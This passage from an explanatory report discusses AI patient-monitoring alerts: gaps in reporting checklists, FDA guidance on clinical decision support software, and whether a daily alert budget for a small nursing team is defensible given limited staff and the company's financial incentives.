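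The experts also dropped two proposed items on health economics, which many saw as a separate kind of evaluation. They left out users' trust because there is no accepted way to measure it. Alert volume can be measured because the software can count its own alerts.

Adding an item to the checklist would not guarantee that researchers reported it. Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, compared 19 studies of AI for glaucoma with the checklist. The studies reported 30.3% of the AI-specific items and 84.7% of the general ones, and none cited the checklist. This is weak evidence that researchers ignore the checklist, because many of the studies came out before it was published in May 2022.

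The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as devices. Its non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) explains which software is exempt. Software that predicts heart failure admissions from daily heart rate, oxygen saturation or blood pressure is not exempt, nor is software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart rate readings and alerts staff to deterioration. FDA reasons that such software supports urgent decisions and gives a specific diagnostic output, and that a clinician with little time is more likely to accept its advice without checking it.

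For exempt software, the guidance recommends that developers describe their validation results and explain each recommendation in a way that avoids "information overload". That phrase refers to the amount of detail given with a recommendation. The guidance sets no figure for alert volume or false alerts, partly because it covers whether software is a device, not how well a device must perform.

Kim and colleagues write that Sentinel's detailed reasoning and human oversight align with the guidance. But its emergency level requires contact within 60 minutes, which looks closer to the regulated examples than to the exempt ones.

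### Does an alert budget accept some deaths?

Setting a budget for how many alerts a team answers each day can seem like deciding in advance to let some patients die. If the budget is 81, the patient ranked 82nd gets no call and may die overnight. That patient's family could reasonably ask who set the budget. On this view, a service should answer every alert, and if it can't, it should hire more nurses or enrol fewer patients.

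Three nurses cannot answer 535 alerts, whether or not a limit is set. Without a budget, the patients who miss out are those whose readings arrived late in the shift or whose alerts looked like many earlier false ones. In the example above, if alerts were not limited and the more sensitive thresholds were kept, the nurses would reach 33 actionable readings a day instead of 52.

A stated budget also strengthens the case for more staff. Each extra nurse adds 27 alerts a day to the budget, about 17 of which would be actionable at Sentinel's PPV. A manager can weigh that figure against a salary more easily than a general complaint that the team is busy.

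The objection still has some force because the company that sets the budget usually also pays the nurses, so a low budget saves it money. The company could present a staffing decision as a clinical one. Having clinicians or the insurer approve the budget, and publishing it beside the rate of missed emergencies, would make that harder. Exempting emergency alerts from the budget would also help, but only if few alerts are classed as emergencies. At Sentinel's rate, there would be 120 emergency alerts a day in the example, 50% more than the three nurses could answer.
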